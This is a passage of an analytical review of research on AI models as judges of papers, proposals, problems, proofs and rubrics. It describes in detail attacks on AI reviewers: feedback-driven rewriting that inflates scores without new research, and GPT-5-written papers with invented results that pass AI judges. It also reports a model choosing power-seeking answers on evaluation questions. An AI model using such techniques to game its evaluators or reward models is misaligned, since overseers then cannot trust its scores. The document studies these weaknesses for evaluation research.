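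Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, used a longer search on 640 manuscripts that five AI conferences had not accepted. The paraphrasing model received its earlier attempts and their scores, so it could look for patterns in what the judge rated highly. Paraphrasing without this feedback raised the average rating of the ICLR manuscripts from 4.2 to 4.6. With feedback, the average rose to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the model and how much of the paper it received.

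The plain paraphrases serve as a control. Kaneko included only manuscripts that the judges had scored below half marks, and some of those scores would have been low by chance and risen on a second reading anyway. The plain paraphrases' rise of 0.4 includes that effect, so most of the larger rise must come from the search. Three doctoral students compared 64 of the abstracts with the originals and found that the high-scoring versions preserved the meaning about as well as the plain paraphrases did. When Kaneko paraphrased the winning abstracts again, part of the gain disappeared, which suggests that the gain depended partly on particular wording.

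In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) let a model revise far more of each paper. The model could reframe the abstract, introduction, discussion and account of earlier research, and it could rephrase the methods without changing the facts. It could not alter the data, figures, equations or numerical results. After each round, the model used the judge's criticisms to plan its next edits.

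Across more than 500 unpublished papers and three judges, the average rating rose by 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. On a smaller set, a single rewrite after one round of reviews raised ratings by 0.25 to 0.33 points, while the full search raised them by 1.02 to 1.53. As in Kaneko's experiment, most of the rise came from repeated feedback rather than from rewriting itself.

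One paper in the study proposed a way to measure the quality of data visualisations and related simplifications of complex data. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated it 3 and criticised it for using only two datasets. The revised paper described the same two datasets as "complementary data regimes". The judge repeated that phrase when listing the paper's strengths, softened its criticism and rated the paper 6. It also repeated the revised paper's claim to be the first to address a problem.

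It was easier to increase the judge's praise than to soften its criticism. Its account of a paper's strengths became more favourable in 86.1% of rounds, but its criticisms became harsher in 31.6%. For papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, ratings stopped rising at about 5.0 to 5.5, so the judges did not ignore the evidence altogether.

Yang and colleagues describe the scientific content as unchanged, but in a blind check of 30 pairs of papers, three people judged that only 20 pairs preserved it. On a scale from 0 to 2, preservation averaged 1.93 for the experimental setup but only 0.97 for the conclusions and main claims. Because the claims changed while the research stayed the same, the experiment is good evidence that a judge rewards stronger claims about the same data, but weaker evidence that it rewards a mere change of wording.

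### Papers with no research behind them

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write complete papers on AI with invented results, using one of five strategies or all of them together. Three older OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) judged the papers, and each paper passed or failed based on their average rating.

Jiang and colleagues set two pass marks by having the same judges rate 200 real ICLR submissions. At the stricter mark, 7, the share of those papers that passed would have been about the same as the share the conference accepted, roughly 32%. Real papers that scored at or above the more lenient mark, 6.67, had at least an even chance of having been accepted by human reviewers.

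| Strategy | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one judge raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extraordinary gains and presents them as a major advance | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Compares the method only with rivals that flatter it | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Adds precise but invented statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polishes terminology, layout and cross-references | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
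| Includes a proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| Combines all five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The strategy with the boldest claim of importance was the most successful, but that alone does not show that presentation swayed the judges. A high rating would have been right if the extraordinary gains had been real, and no one can tell from the text alone that a competent forger never ran the experiments. The study also did not compare the judges with human reviewers, so it is unclear how many of these papers would have fooled people.

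A more serious failure is that the judges often gave acceptance-level ratings to papers they had themselves flagged for integrity concerns. o3 flagged about 26% to 51% of the papers, depending on the strategy, and gave acceptance-level ratings to between 26% and 52% of those it flagged. o4-mini gave such ratings to at least half of the papers it flagged, and to all of them under three of the strategies. But it flagged no more than about 8% of papers, so its figures rest on very few cases.

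Jiang and colleagues explicitly asked AI judges to check 50 fabricated and 50 real papers for fraud, but this did not solve the problem. The share of papers that drew an integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the additional acceptances may have been real papers. Only o3 was clearly better than guessing at telling fabricated papers from real ones, with 67% correct, compared with 50% for GPT-4.1 and 46% for o4-mini. Evidently, a judge can describe a serious fault in its comments without counting it in the rating, unless the rubric connects the two.

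### Do judges recognise merit when nobody manipulates the framing?

AI judges can tell good finished papers from bad ones to some extent, which is why their sensitivity to framing matters. Yang and colleagues had three judges rate 64 real ICLR submissions, and the correlation with the average human rating was between 0.58 and 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match. A judge with a correlation of 0.6 would pick the higher-rated of two papers roughly 70% of the time.

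A research proposal is a harder case because it has no results yet, so a judge must estimate the value of an idea from its description. The evidence on proposals is mostly weaker:

- In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), the best model at ranking proposals for the same research question was GPT-4.1. Its rankings correspond to agreement with a human panel on roughly 71% of pairs, against 79% for an individual human reviewer.
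- In *Ideation Arena* (2026), Claude 4.5 Opus matched expert preferences between model-written ideas 66.8% of the time, averaged over five qualities, and GPT-4o 59.4%.
- In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched scientists' own preferences in 53% to 60% of pairs.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers compared proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

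Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs luck can easily shift the result by up to ten points in either direction, so 60% is only weak evidence of skill. Experts also found these pairs clear, so a judge may do no better on less clear ones.

Expert preference is an imperfect measure of merit. The experts disagreed with one another in nearly a quarter of cases, according to the TASTE estimate, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded, so a model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right.

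In *Beyond Better Ideas*, AI judges' scores were closer to human scores on detail and clarity than on novelty and feasibility. Kousha and Thelwall describe a study by Machado (2026) in which GPT-4o chose between grant proposals from a set of 139. Human funders favoured the proposals that reviewers had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o did not. An AI judge may therefore give a higher score for the word "novel" without favouring work that experts consider new.

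This matters most for texts that models write. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports a blind expert review in which model-written research proposals came closest to published human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A judge that relied on presentation would therefore overrate these proposals.

### Is clear writing not a merit in itself?

An author could object that this treats good writing as a trick. Clear papers are more useful than obscure ones, and the ICLR form has a score for presentation. If a better abstract helps a judge find a real contribution it had missed, the higher rating corrects an error.

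Some of the results fit this view. Signposting a paper's contributions raised its rating, and signposts help readers. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the two most successful kinds of edit were a new account of how the paper relates to earlier research and a longer discussion of its results. Both can contain real information. They accept that the same edit can be honest clarification or manipulation, depending on whether the framing matches the research.

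But clarity does not explain which scores rose. When Li, Zhang and colleagues raised an overall rating, the scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation. Soundness depends mainly on the methods and the evidence, which a new abstract does not change. The judge could already reward better writing through the presentation score.

The successful abstracts did not read more smoothly either. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured fluency by how predictable the text was to another language model, and found that the rewritten abstracts were slightly less fluent than the originals. The other two strategies made no obvious difference to fluency. Ordinary polishing was also among the least useful edits in Yang and colleagues' study. Their system kept 27.8% of the revisions that included polishing, compared with 49.3% of those that repositioned the paper among earlier work.

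The penalty for caution is also hard to defend. "Our results suggest that this method may be new" is as clear as "we present the first such method", and it is the better sentence if the author is unsure.

If clearer writing revealed hidden merit, strong papers should also gain more from it than weak ones. But Li, Wang and colleagues found that the effect of rewriting did not consistently rise or fall with human reviewers' ratings of the papers. The judge's own first rating predicted the effect much better. Low ratings tended to rise and high ones to fall, partly because an unusually low or high rating is often a fluke that a second review does not repeat. This may also partly explain why Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the papers a judge had first rejected were the easiest to improve.

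Human reviewers may well respond to framing too. Kaneko, like Yang and colleagues, asked people to check whether the revised texts kept their meaning, not to review the papers, so we can't tell from their experiments whether people would have raised their ratings less than the AI judges did.

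## Can a judge tell a hard problem from one that only sounds hard?

It may take years to find out whether a research idea is important, but anyone can test how hard a problem is by trying to solve it. Researchers can therefore compare a judge's rating of a problem with how well people or models do on it. A judge's overall verdict on difficulty or quality is often only weakly related to those results or to expert opinion. Judges do better when they rate the specific knowledge and skills a problem requires.

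### A contest problem with an "aha moment"

In 2025 a hobby programmer asked Claude 3.7, then a recent Anthropic model, to write problems for Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Each contest has six or seven problems, labelled from A (the easiest) onwards. The programmer usually solved only problems A to D in the middle division, and wanted a new problem D.

A plain request produced a boring, easy problem. The programmer then had Claude write more detailed instructions and edited them slightly. The instructions asked for a non-obvious but elegant solution and an "aha moment" when the solver finds the key idea. Claude responded with "Balanced Delivery Routes", in which several trucks each serve a run of neighbouring distribution centres along a line, and the aim is to minimise the busiest truck's load.

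Without the trucks, this is a textbook task: split a list of numbers into K runs so that the largest total is as small as possible. The standard solution works like this:

1. Pick a limit for the load of any one truck.
2. Fill the trucks greedily. The first truck takes centres in order until the next one would push it over the limit, then the second truck starts, and so on.
3. If K trucks or fewer are enough, try a lower limit. If not, try a higher one.
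4. Choose each new limit halfway through the range that remains (a binary search) until only one value is left.

Claude's version allowed up to 100,000 centres with up to a billion packages each. Even then, about 47 halvings are enough, and a computer can do that well within the two-second time limit.

Claude got its own first example wrong. The loads were 2, 8, 5, 1 and 9, with three trucks, and Claude answered 9. But with a limit of 9, the trucks must carry 2, then 8, then 5 and 1, then 9, which takes four trucks. With a limit of 10, the first truck can carry both 2 and 8, so three trucks are enough and the answer is 10. Claude included this split in its explanation, but said a better one existed and then presented a split in which one truck carried 13.

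The programmer nevertheless enjoyed the problem. After considering a more complicated method, they had an "aha moment" and rated the problem at the easier end of D, or perhaps C. A textbook task can still surprise someone who does not recognise it, so difficulty depends partly on the solver.

The programmer next asked for a problem E that fewer than a quarter of the division's contestants would solve. Claude wrote a story about an archaeologist collecting artefacts, and the programmer, who rarely solved E problems, saw the solution at once. When asked for something harder, Claude wrote "Quantum Network Optimization", about a changing network of quantum bits, which neither of them could solve. Claude's attempt looked plausible at first but ignored the changes to the network. Another reader thought Claude had added conditions to a classic problem about paths without checking that it was still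 solvable. The reader strongly doubted that it was.

All three problems have a story and several interacting conditions, so a judge would have to try to solve them to discover that one is standard, one is routine and one may be impossible. No judge scored these problems, and three examples from one old model only illustrate the difficulty of judging.

### Guessing difficulty from the wording

In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) gave GPT-4o the text of 1,825 problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and asked it to label each one easy, medium or hard. GPT-4o matched the site's label for 37.75% of them. LeetCode labels 385 of the problems hard, so either easy or medium must account for at least half of the other 1,440. Giving all 1,825 problems that label would have matched LeetCode at least 39% of the time.

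A fairly simple statistical model reached 86%, but the comparison is unfair because it received information that GPT-4o did not. It was given each problem's acceptance rate, the share of submitted solutions that succeed, which is a measure of difficulty. It also received the limits on input size, while Tabib and Deedar removed or reworded such numbers for GPT-4o. These limits matter because a method that compares every pair of items may be fast enough for 1,000 items but far too slow for 100,000. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o could not infer difficulty from the wording alone, but it did not test how well GPT-4o would do with the complete problem.

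Tabib and Deedar also had GPT-4o write 385 new problems based on 21 of LeetCode's hard ones. They told it that the new problems had to be hard, with large inputs and tight limits. They then removed any comments about difficulty and asked GPT-4o to label each problem's difficulty.

| GPT-4o's label | LeetCode's hard problems | GPT-4o's own "hard" problems |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 83.4% | 0% |
| Medium | 11.2% | 99.7% |
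| Hard | 5.5% | 0.3% |

Nobody tried to solve the problems GPT-4o wrote, so the second column of results has two possible explanations. GPT-4o may have failed to write hard problems and then labelled them correctly. Tabib and Deedar instead see a contradiction, since GPT-4o was meant to write hard problems.

The difference between the two columns is more worrying, because a developer who used these labels to choose the harder set would pick GPT-4o's own problems over ones that LeetCode rates as hard. Part of the difference may come from the large inputs in the new problems, since the real ones no longer included explicit limits.

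### Judges that agree with one another

*AutoCode* suggests that judges may not disagree about poor ratings, which would make those ratings harder to catch. Its system had a model alter an existing Codeforces problem and write two solutions, a fast one and a slow one that is very unlikely to be wrong. The system kept a problem only if the two solutions gave the same answers. This raised the share of correct fast solutions from 86% to 94%. A slow solution of this kind would have returned 10, not 9, for Claude's delivery example.

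Top competitive programmers then graded the problems and considered 3.2% good enough for the leading international contests. The table compares the ratings from OpenAI's o3 with those from the experts and GPT-4o.

| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| o3 and experts, on novelty | 0.11 |
| o3 and experts, on quality | 0.07 |
| Experts with one another, on quality | 0.71 |
| o3 and GPT-4o | 0.72 |

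The two judges agreed with each other as closely as the experts did, but o3's ratings were almost unrelated to the experts'. A developer who checked o3's ratings against GPT-4o's would have trusted them more without good reason.

A model's estimate of a problem's difficulty predicted quality slightly better than its direct rating of quality did. Experts tended to give harder problems higher quality scores, with a correlation of up to 0.60. The model's difficulty estimates had a correlation of about 0.18 with the experts' quality scores. They therefore account for only about 3% of the variation in quality and are little use for choosing individual problems.

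*AutoCode* also found that models tend to build problems by combining known techniques, and that these problems test knowledge and laborious programming more than clever observation. This may help explain the mismatch, because a reader can see from the text that a problem combines several techniques but may have to solve it to find a clever observation.

A test of newer models had more favourable results, although it used research ideas rather than problems. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and two AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, compared 150 pairs of ideas. The AI judges read each pair in both orders. GPT-5.6 Sol and a human preferred opposite ideas in 10.0% of cases, compared with 7.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and a human, and 10.0% for two humans.

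These figures count a tie as compatible with any preference, which makes agreement easier. When a tie counted as agreement only with another tie, the judges agreed with humans in about 64% of cases, humans agreed with one another in 44%, and the two judges agreed with each other in 82%. The judges still shared opinions that people did not, though to a much lesser extent than in *AutoCode*. Each pair contained one idea from the paper's own system and one from a rival method, so the result may not apply to ideas closer in quality.

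### Information that a model does not report

A model can rate difficulty poorly and still contain useful information about it. As a model processes a problem, its internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, and a simple formula called a linear probe can be trained to predict a property of the text from them. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) trained probes to predict difficulty from the internal activity of 60 models and tested them on problems not used in training.

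The best probe's ranking correlated with the real order of difficulty at 0.88 on American school mathematics contests and 0.81 on Codeforces problems. Both sets of difficulty scores came from people's results. On a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, whose difficulty scores came from other models' results, the best correlation was only 0.58.

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode what people find hard better than what models find hard. But the human and model scores came from different problems, which could explain some of the gap. Primary-school problems probably vary less in difficulty, which would make them harder to rank. Both sets of scores also came from attempts to solve the problems, so the experiment did not compare people's opinions of difficulty with models' opinions.

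The high correlations still matter for judges because, if a probe can recover difficulty from a model's internal activity, a bad rating from the same model need not mean that the information is missing. But the probe, unlike an ordinary judge, was trained on hundreds of problems with known difficulty. It may also have learned to recognise topics or styles common in harder contests, in which case a problem that imitated the style without the difficulty could fool it too.

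### What counts as interesting

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to think about school contest problems for at least a minute each, then rate them for interest and difficulty. Twelve models rated the same problems, and their average interest ratings explained 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings, depending on the model. One half of the participants' ratings explained 72% of the variation in the other half's. The best models therefore predicted people's average interest ratings about as well as another group of people would.

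The choice of problems probably raised the correlation. There were only 18, and Mishra and colleagues included one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", to catch careless participants. A judge can improve its correlation just by rating that sum as dull.

The models also rated interest and difficulty almost as if they were the same quality. Difficulty ratings accounted for at least 90% of the variation in interest ratings for reasoning models, compared with 47% for the average participant. A separate criterion for interest may therefore add little when a reasoning model is the judge, and any error in its difficulty rating would count twice.

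The models agreed with people much less on problems that models had written. Three models wrote 90 contest problems, Mishra and colleagues removed the invalid ones, and 30 new participants rated a selection of the rest. The best judge's correlation with the participants was 0.34, which accounts for about 11% of the variation and could be due to chance. Models that had matched people well on the first set were not reliably better on this one.

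Part of the drop may come from a narrower range of quality, since the writers were told to make every problem interesting. But a developer using a model-written benchmark faces the same situation, so success on human-written problems is not enough to show that a judge can choose among model-written ones.

An average also hides disagreement. Mishra and colleagues asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much features such as a simple and elegant statement add to a problem's interest. Their answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models, asked the same questions 50 times, used only one or two points on the scale for each feature.

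### Elegance and insight in proofs

It makes sense to fault a judge's ratings of elegance or insight only if experts agree on them. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) found considerable agreement when people compared two proofs of the same result. They counted identical preferences as 100% agreement, a preference from one person and a tie from the other as 50%, and opposite preferences as 0%. Agreement among three of the paper's authors was 87% on insight and 89% on elegance.

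The authors had worked together and might have shared the same tastes, so they also recruited an outsider with Olympiad experience. The outsider agreed with them 82% of the time on insight and 73% on elegance, though each figure comes from only 22 pairs of proofs. People seem to mean something similar by "insight" and "elegance", at least in competition mathematics, though elegance may depend more on taste.

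Petrov and colleagues chose narrower qualities than insight or elegance for their benchmark, including how far a proof avoids heavy calculation and how easy its argument is to follow. They tried two ways of asking a judge about these qualities and compared its verdicts with people's.

| Quality | Judge compares two proofs | Judge scores each proof from 0 to 10 with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids heavy calculation | 82.1% agreement | 66.7% agreement |
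| Is easy to follow | 85.3% agreement | 66.1% agreement |

Under the rubric for the second quality, the judge had to find a proof's hardest concept and place it on a scale from middle-school to research mathematics. Petrov and colleagues found that models sometimes lacked the background knowledge to apply such a scale, and that fixed rules missed many cases. The human markers had similar trouble scoring proofs from 0 to 5. Comparing two proofs of the same result is easier because some results need a long calculation no matter how good the proof is.

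But a judge comparing proofs can also favor an incorrect one. Models that failed to solve a problem often wrote proofs that looked elegant, so Petrov and colleagues normally compared only correct proofs. When they included incorrect ones, the five most accurate models' ratings fell in 18 of 20 cases, while the other models' ratings rose in 26 of 32. One weaker model, Step-3.5-Flash, had its rating for avoiding calculation rise by 326 points, enough to raise its chance of winning a comparison from 50% to about 69%. Its incorrect solutions often gave high-level arguments that did not work.

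The judge may have answered the question accurately, because a proof that skips the hard part contains less calculation. The mistake was to compare style before checking that the proofs were correct. Problems need the same check, since a problem with no valid solution should not earn credit for depth.

### Can judges spot a flawed proof?

Checking correctness first only helps if the judge can do it. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 272 advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics problems. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking them. Seven AI judges then marked the same proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

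| Marker | Share of all proofs passed | Share of flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | 0% by definition |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', but partly because its errors cancelled out. It passed almost 40% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the sound ones. An overall pass rate is therefore a poor test of a judge.

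A proof counted as flawed even if the experts gave it 0.75, so some of these errors came from missing one gap in a mostly good argument. Missing such a gap matters when an author claims that a hard problem has a short proof, but the proof assumes the difficult step without justifying it, because a judge that accepts the proof will also accept the claim. Claude's solution to the quantum network problem had a similar fault.

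Appearance played some part in the judges' errors. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give higher marks to proofs containing more LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas. The correlations were below 0.17, so this feature accounts for less than 3% of the variation. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks showed no such pattern. Gonzalez and colleagues also report that judges often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure where experts objected to missing assumptions or broken logic.

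The size and direction of the errors depended on the subject. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object, Llama 4 Maverick's marks averaged 0.36 above the experts'. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 gave marks about 0.15 below the experts', apparently because the experts accepted proofs that left out routine steps. Subtracting a fixed amount from a lenient judge's marks would not correct both kinds of error.

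Gonzalez and colleagues also gave the judges a stricter rubric, which penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts was 0.69 under the original rubric and 0.67 under the stricter one. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that better rubrics have limited power to improve a judge. But the experts had marked with the original rubric, so there was little reason to expect the stricter one to bring the judge's marks closer to theirs. The experiment is better evidence that judges only partly follow a new rule. The average mark for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, for example, fell only from 0.957 to 0.926.

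### Higher scores for model-written questions

Judges have also scored questions with no mathematical solution to check. In 2022, Anthropic published about 24,500 multiple-choice questions designed to reveal risky tendencies in AI models, such as a desire for power. People wrote about a third and a model wrote the rest. Two years later, researchers in an AI safety training programme had GPT-4o mini score every question from 1 to 10, using a rubric that covered relevance to the risk, correct labelling and freedom from distracting details.

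The model-written questions averaged 8.1, the human-written ones 7.2, and examples by Anthropic's own researchers 7.5. The judge may have been right, since some human-written questions had faults such as missing answers, and the scores matched the researchers' own impressions when they checked a sample. An Anthropic model wrote the questions and an OpenAI model judged them, so the higher scores were not simply a model's bias toward its own work.

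However, Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions on that subject and 88% of the model-written ones. At least one set must be misleading about how often the model seeks power, and we cannot tell which from the judge's scores.

The researchers also tested questions more directly by asking a model for its most and least power-seeking answers. If the model could not produce both, the question was probably unclear or mislabelled, or made the model refuse. They used newer models to write new questions and discarded any that the judge scored below 7. The new questions passed the direct test more often than the original ones in most categories but less often in some, so a high score from the judge did not guarantee that a question worked.

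### Rating what a solver needs

The best evidence in favour of judges appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues had GPT-4o, the model that did so badly on LeetCode problems, rate questions from many public benchmarks. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates what a question demands rather than whether it is deep. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines these demands as the knowledge and thinking that a fully competent solver needs to answer correctly.

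Some of ADeLe's 19 scales cover thinking, such as logical reasoning or picking out the relevant information, and others cover knowledge of particular fields. Zhou and colleagues then trained a statistical model to use a question's ratings on these scales to predict whether each of 15 language models would answer it correctly.

The table shows how well the predictions worked. Each figure is the probability that a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect predictions would give 1.

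| Ratings used | Similar questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 scales | 0.838 | 0.812 | 0.735 |
| The six most informative scales | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only length, unfamiliarity and how hard the answer is to guess | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| All scales except those three | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |

The third row shows that length, unfamiliarity and the chance of guessing predicted a good deal of models' success and failure, though they have little to do with depth. ADeLe rates them separately, so a developer can see when a question is hard only because it is long. A single difficulty score would mix them with the reasoning required. The last row shows that the other scales worked well without these three factors.

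Zhou and colleagues also tried a version that needs no trained predictor. They first estimated a model's ability on each scale from its past results. If the model's ability on scale $i$ is $a_i$ and the question's demand is $d_i$, the chance of meeting that demand is

$$\sigma(a_i-d_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i-d_i)}}$$

This is 0.5 when ability equals demand, about 0.95 when ability is three levels higher and about 0.05 when it is three levels lower. The prediction combines 18 of these values with $g$, the chance of guessing the answer:

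$$S=\left(\frac{1}{19}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sigma(a_i-d_i)^r+g^r\right]\right)^{1/r}$$

The number $r$ controls how much a single weakness matters. If there were only two values, 0.95 and 0.05, an ordinary average ($r=1$) would give 0.5, as if great strength in one skill made up for the lack of another, while $r=0.25$ would give about 0.28. Using $r=0.25$ predicted success slightly better than an ordinary average did (0.757 against 0.741 on the table's measure). One missing skill can be enough to make a problem hard, and a rubric that adds up points for insight, elegance and breadth cannot represent that.

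These ratings differ from a verdict on depth because the detailed scales describe work that a solver has to do, so praise for a problem's elegance gives the judge no direct reason to raise a rating. The ratings are also tested against real attempts, whereas a score for depth usually has no outcome that could prove it wrong.

But the predictions were for public benchmark questions, which nobody had written to raise their demand ratings. They were also less accurate for benchmarks the predictor had not seen, the case most like a newly written test. An author could still inflate apparent demands by adding technical terms or unnecessary conditions. The definition also assumes that a correct answer exists. A judge could rate "Quantum Network Optimization" highly for reasoning and specialist knowledge, and those ratings would not show that the problem may be impossible.

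## What goes wrong in rubrics that models write?

ADeLe's ratings depend on carefully defined scales, but many developers have a model write new criteria for each task. These criteria tend to miss requirements that people consider essential and add less important ones, including some about form. Rubrics written by people also have faults, and some of these rubrics give credit for presentation too.

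### Human criteria against a model's own

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. The two answers in each pair respond to the same instruction, on a subject such as coding, science or safety. The selection favours pairs that are easy to misjudge, for example because the worse answer is at least one and a half times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident.

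Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Seven judges chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric a model generated from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often they chose the answer that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Model-written rubric | Human rubric | Gain from human rubric (points) |
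|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

The gap is 27 percentage points, though Zhang and colleagues call it 27%. Guessing would score 50%, so most judges gained little from a model-written rubric and a lot from a human-written one.

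The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues kept some pairs because judge models had reasoned badly about them, so the test contains more than the usual share of cases that models get wrong. They did not similarly select pairs that people found hard.

Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The best of them, CheckEval, starts from general criteria that people have chosen, so it had some human help.

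Between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call these "hallucinations", which is too harsh because most human rubrics had only four to six criteria, while three of the methods averaged at least 13. If a human rubric had five criteria and a model wrote 15 that included all five, two thirds of the model's list would still count as hallucinated. The human criteria that models missed are clearer evidence of a fault than the extra ones they wrote.

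Using more compute to generate or revise rubrics did not help. When GPT-4o mini used 32 generated rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57%. Having the model revise its rubric changed accuracy by about one point at most. With two randomly chosen human criteria per instruction, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%, and with eight it reached 85.3%. Perhaps a model mostly repeats the kinds of criteria it already tends to write, so further attempts seldom supply the missing ones.

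### An impossible request

RubricBench includes an instruction to write a general Java program that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases". SQL is a standard language for querying databases, and MongoDB is a database system with its own query format. No program could realistically convert everything people can write in SQL.

The human-written rubric requires an answer to acknowledge this, define which queries the program supports and provide code for those queries. The model-written rubric treats "all cases" as a requirement. It also requires a particular software library and code structure, neither of which the user requested.

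Answer A contains a partial converter and a claim that it handles every case. Answer B contains a program for a limited set of queries and an explanation that handling every case is impossible. B wins under the human rubric because its code works and its limits are stated honestly. Under the model-written rubric, A passes the checklist and B fails for being incomplete. The false claim of completeness therefore helps A, much as the boastful note helped Problem A in the invented example.

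In another case, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total. The rate matters because a single deposit would more than double at 3% a year and grow almost sixfold at 6%. Still, some users would prefer a calculation with a clearly stated assumption to a question, so the human-written rubric reflects only one reasonable view.

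Both examples involve a premise that a good answer should challenge. Safety instructions often do too, since the right response may be to refuse, and a refusal has few ways to earn points on a checklist of things to include. Gemini 3 Flash chose the preferred answer in 25% to 29% of the safety pairs with model-written rubrics, well below chance, compared with 89% to 91% with human rubrics.

A judge can reach the wrong verdict even with a good rubric. In one coding example, the human-written rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that answer B did not provide one, but chose B anyway for its better explanation. Judges made a similar error when they gave high ratings to fabricated research papers even after flagging them.

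### Eight kinds of fault

RubricBench measures how much harm a poor rubric does but describes its faults only roughly. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) classifies those faults. Three experts examined 85 rubrics from five sources, two human-written and three model-written, producing 255 sets of annotations. The experts first wrote free-form criticisms, from which GPT-5.2 proposed a list of fault types. The experts then applied and revised the list over four rounds, until they found no new kinds of fault in new rubrics.

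The examples below show how most of the faults can reward presentation, although Qi and colleagues do not sort the faults on that basis. The low-signal example is invented, and the rest come from RIFT.

| Fault | Example | How presentation can earn credit |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | A summary gets 10 points for being "clear and sufficiently detailed" | The judge has only its own impression to go on |
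| Non-atomic (several requirements in one criterion) | A summary gets 10 points for being clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging | Good style can help to win points meant for accuracy |
| Ungrounded | Invoice totals get 10 points for being correct, but the judge has no list of correct totals | A confident wrong total can pass for a right one |
| Misaligned or rigid | A haiku needs at least five academic citations | The unnecessary requirement may concern form |
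| Missing criteria | The user wants a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and language | Only surface qualities count |
| Hackable | A recommendation gets 5 points for ten advantages and 5 for ten disadvantages, relevant or not | Padding earns points directly |
| Low signal | An essay gets full marks for being on topic and having an ending | Good and bad texts score alike, so presentation gains no particular advantage |
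| Redundant | "Clear writing", "Clarity of prose" and "Writing is easy to understand" earn 5 points each | One quality of style counts three times |

The hackable type is the most relevant to depth. It includes rubrics that reward a text for asserting a quality, such as that a place is "quiet" or has "fast Wi-Fi", without requiring evidence. The criterion "Requires a non-obvious insight", from the invented rubric for mathematics problems, has the same weakness if the judge is allowed to accept the author's claim without checking it. It is also subjective, because the rubric doesn't define "non-obvious".

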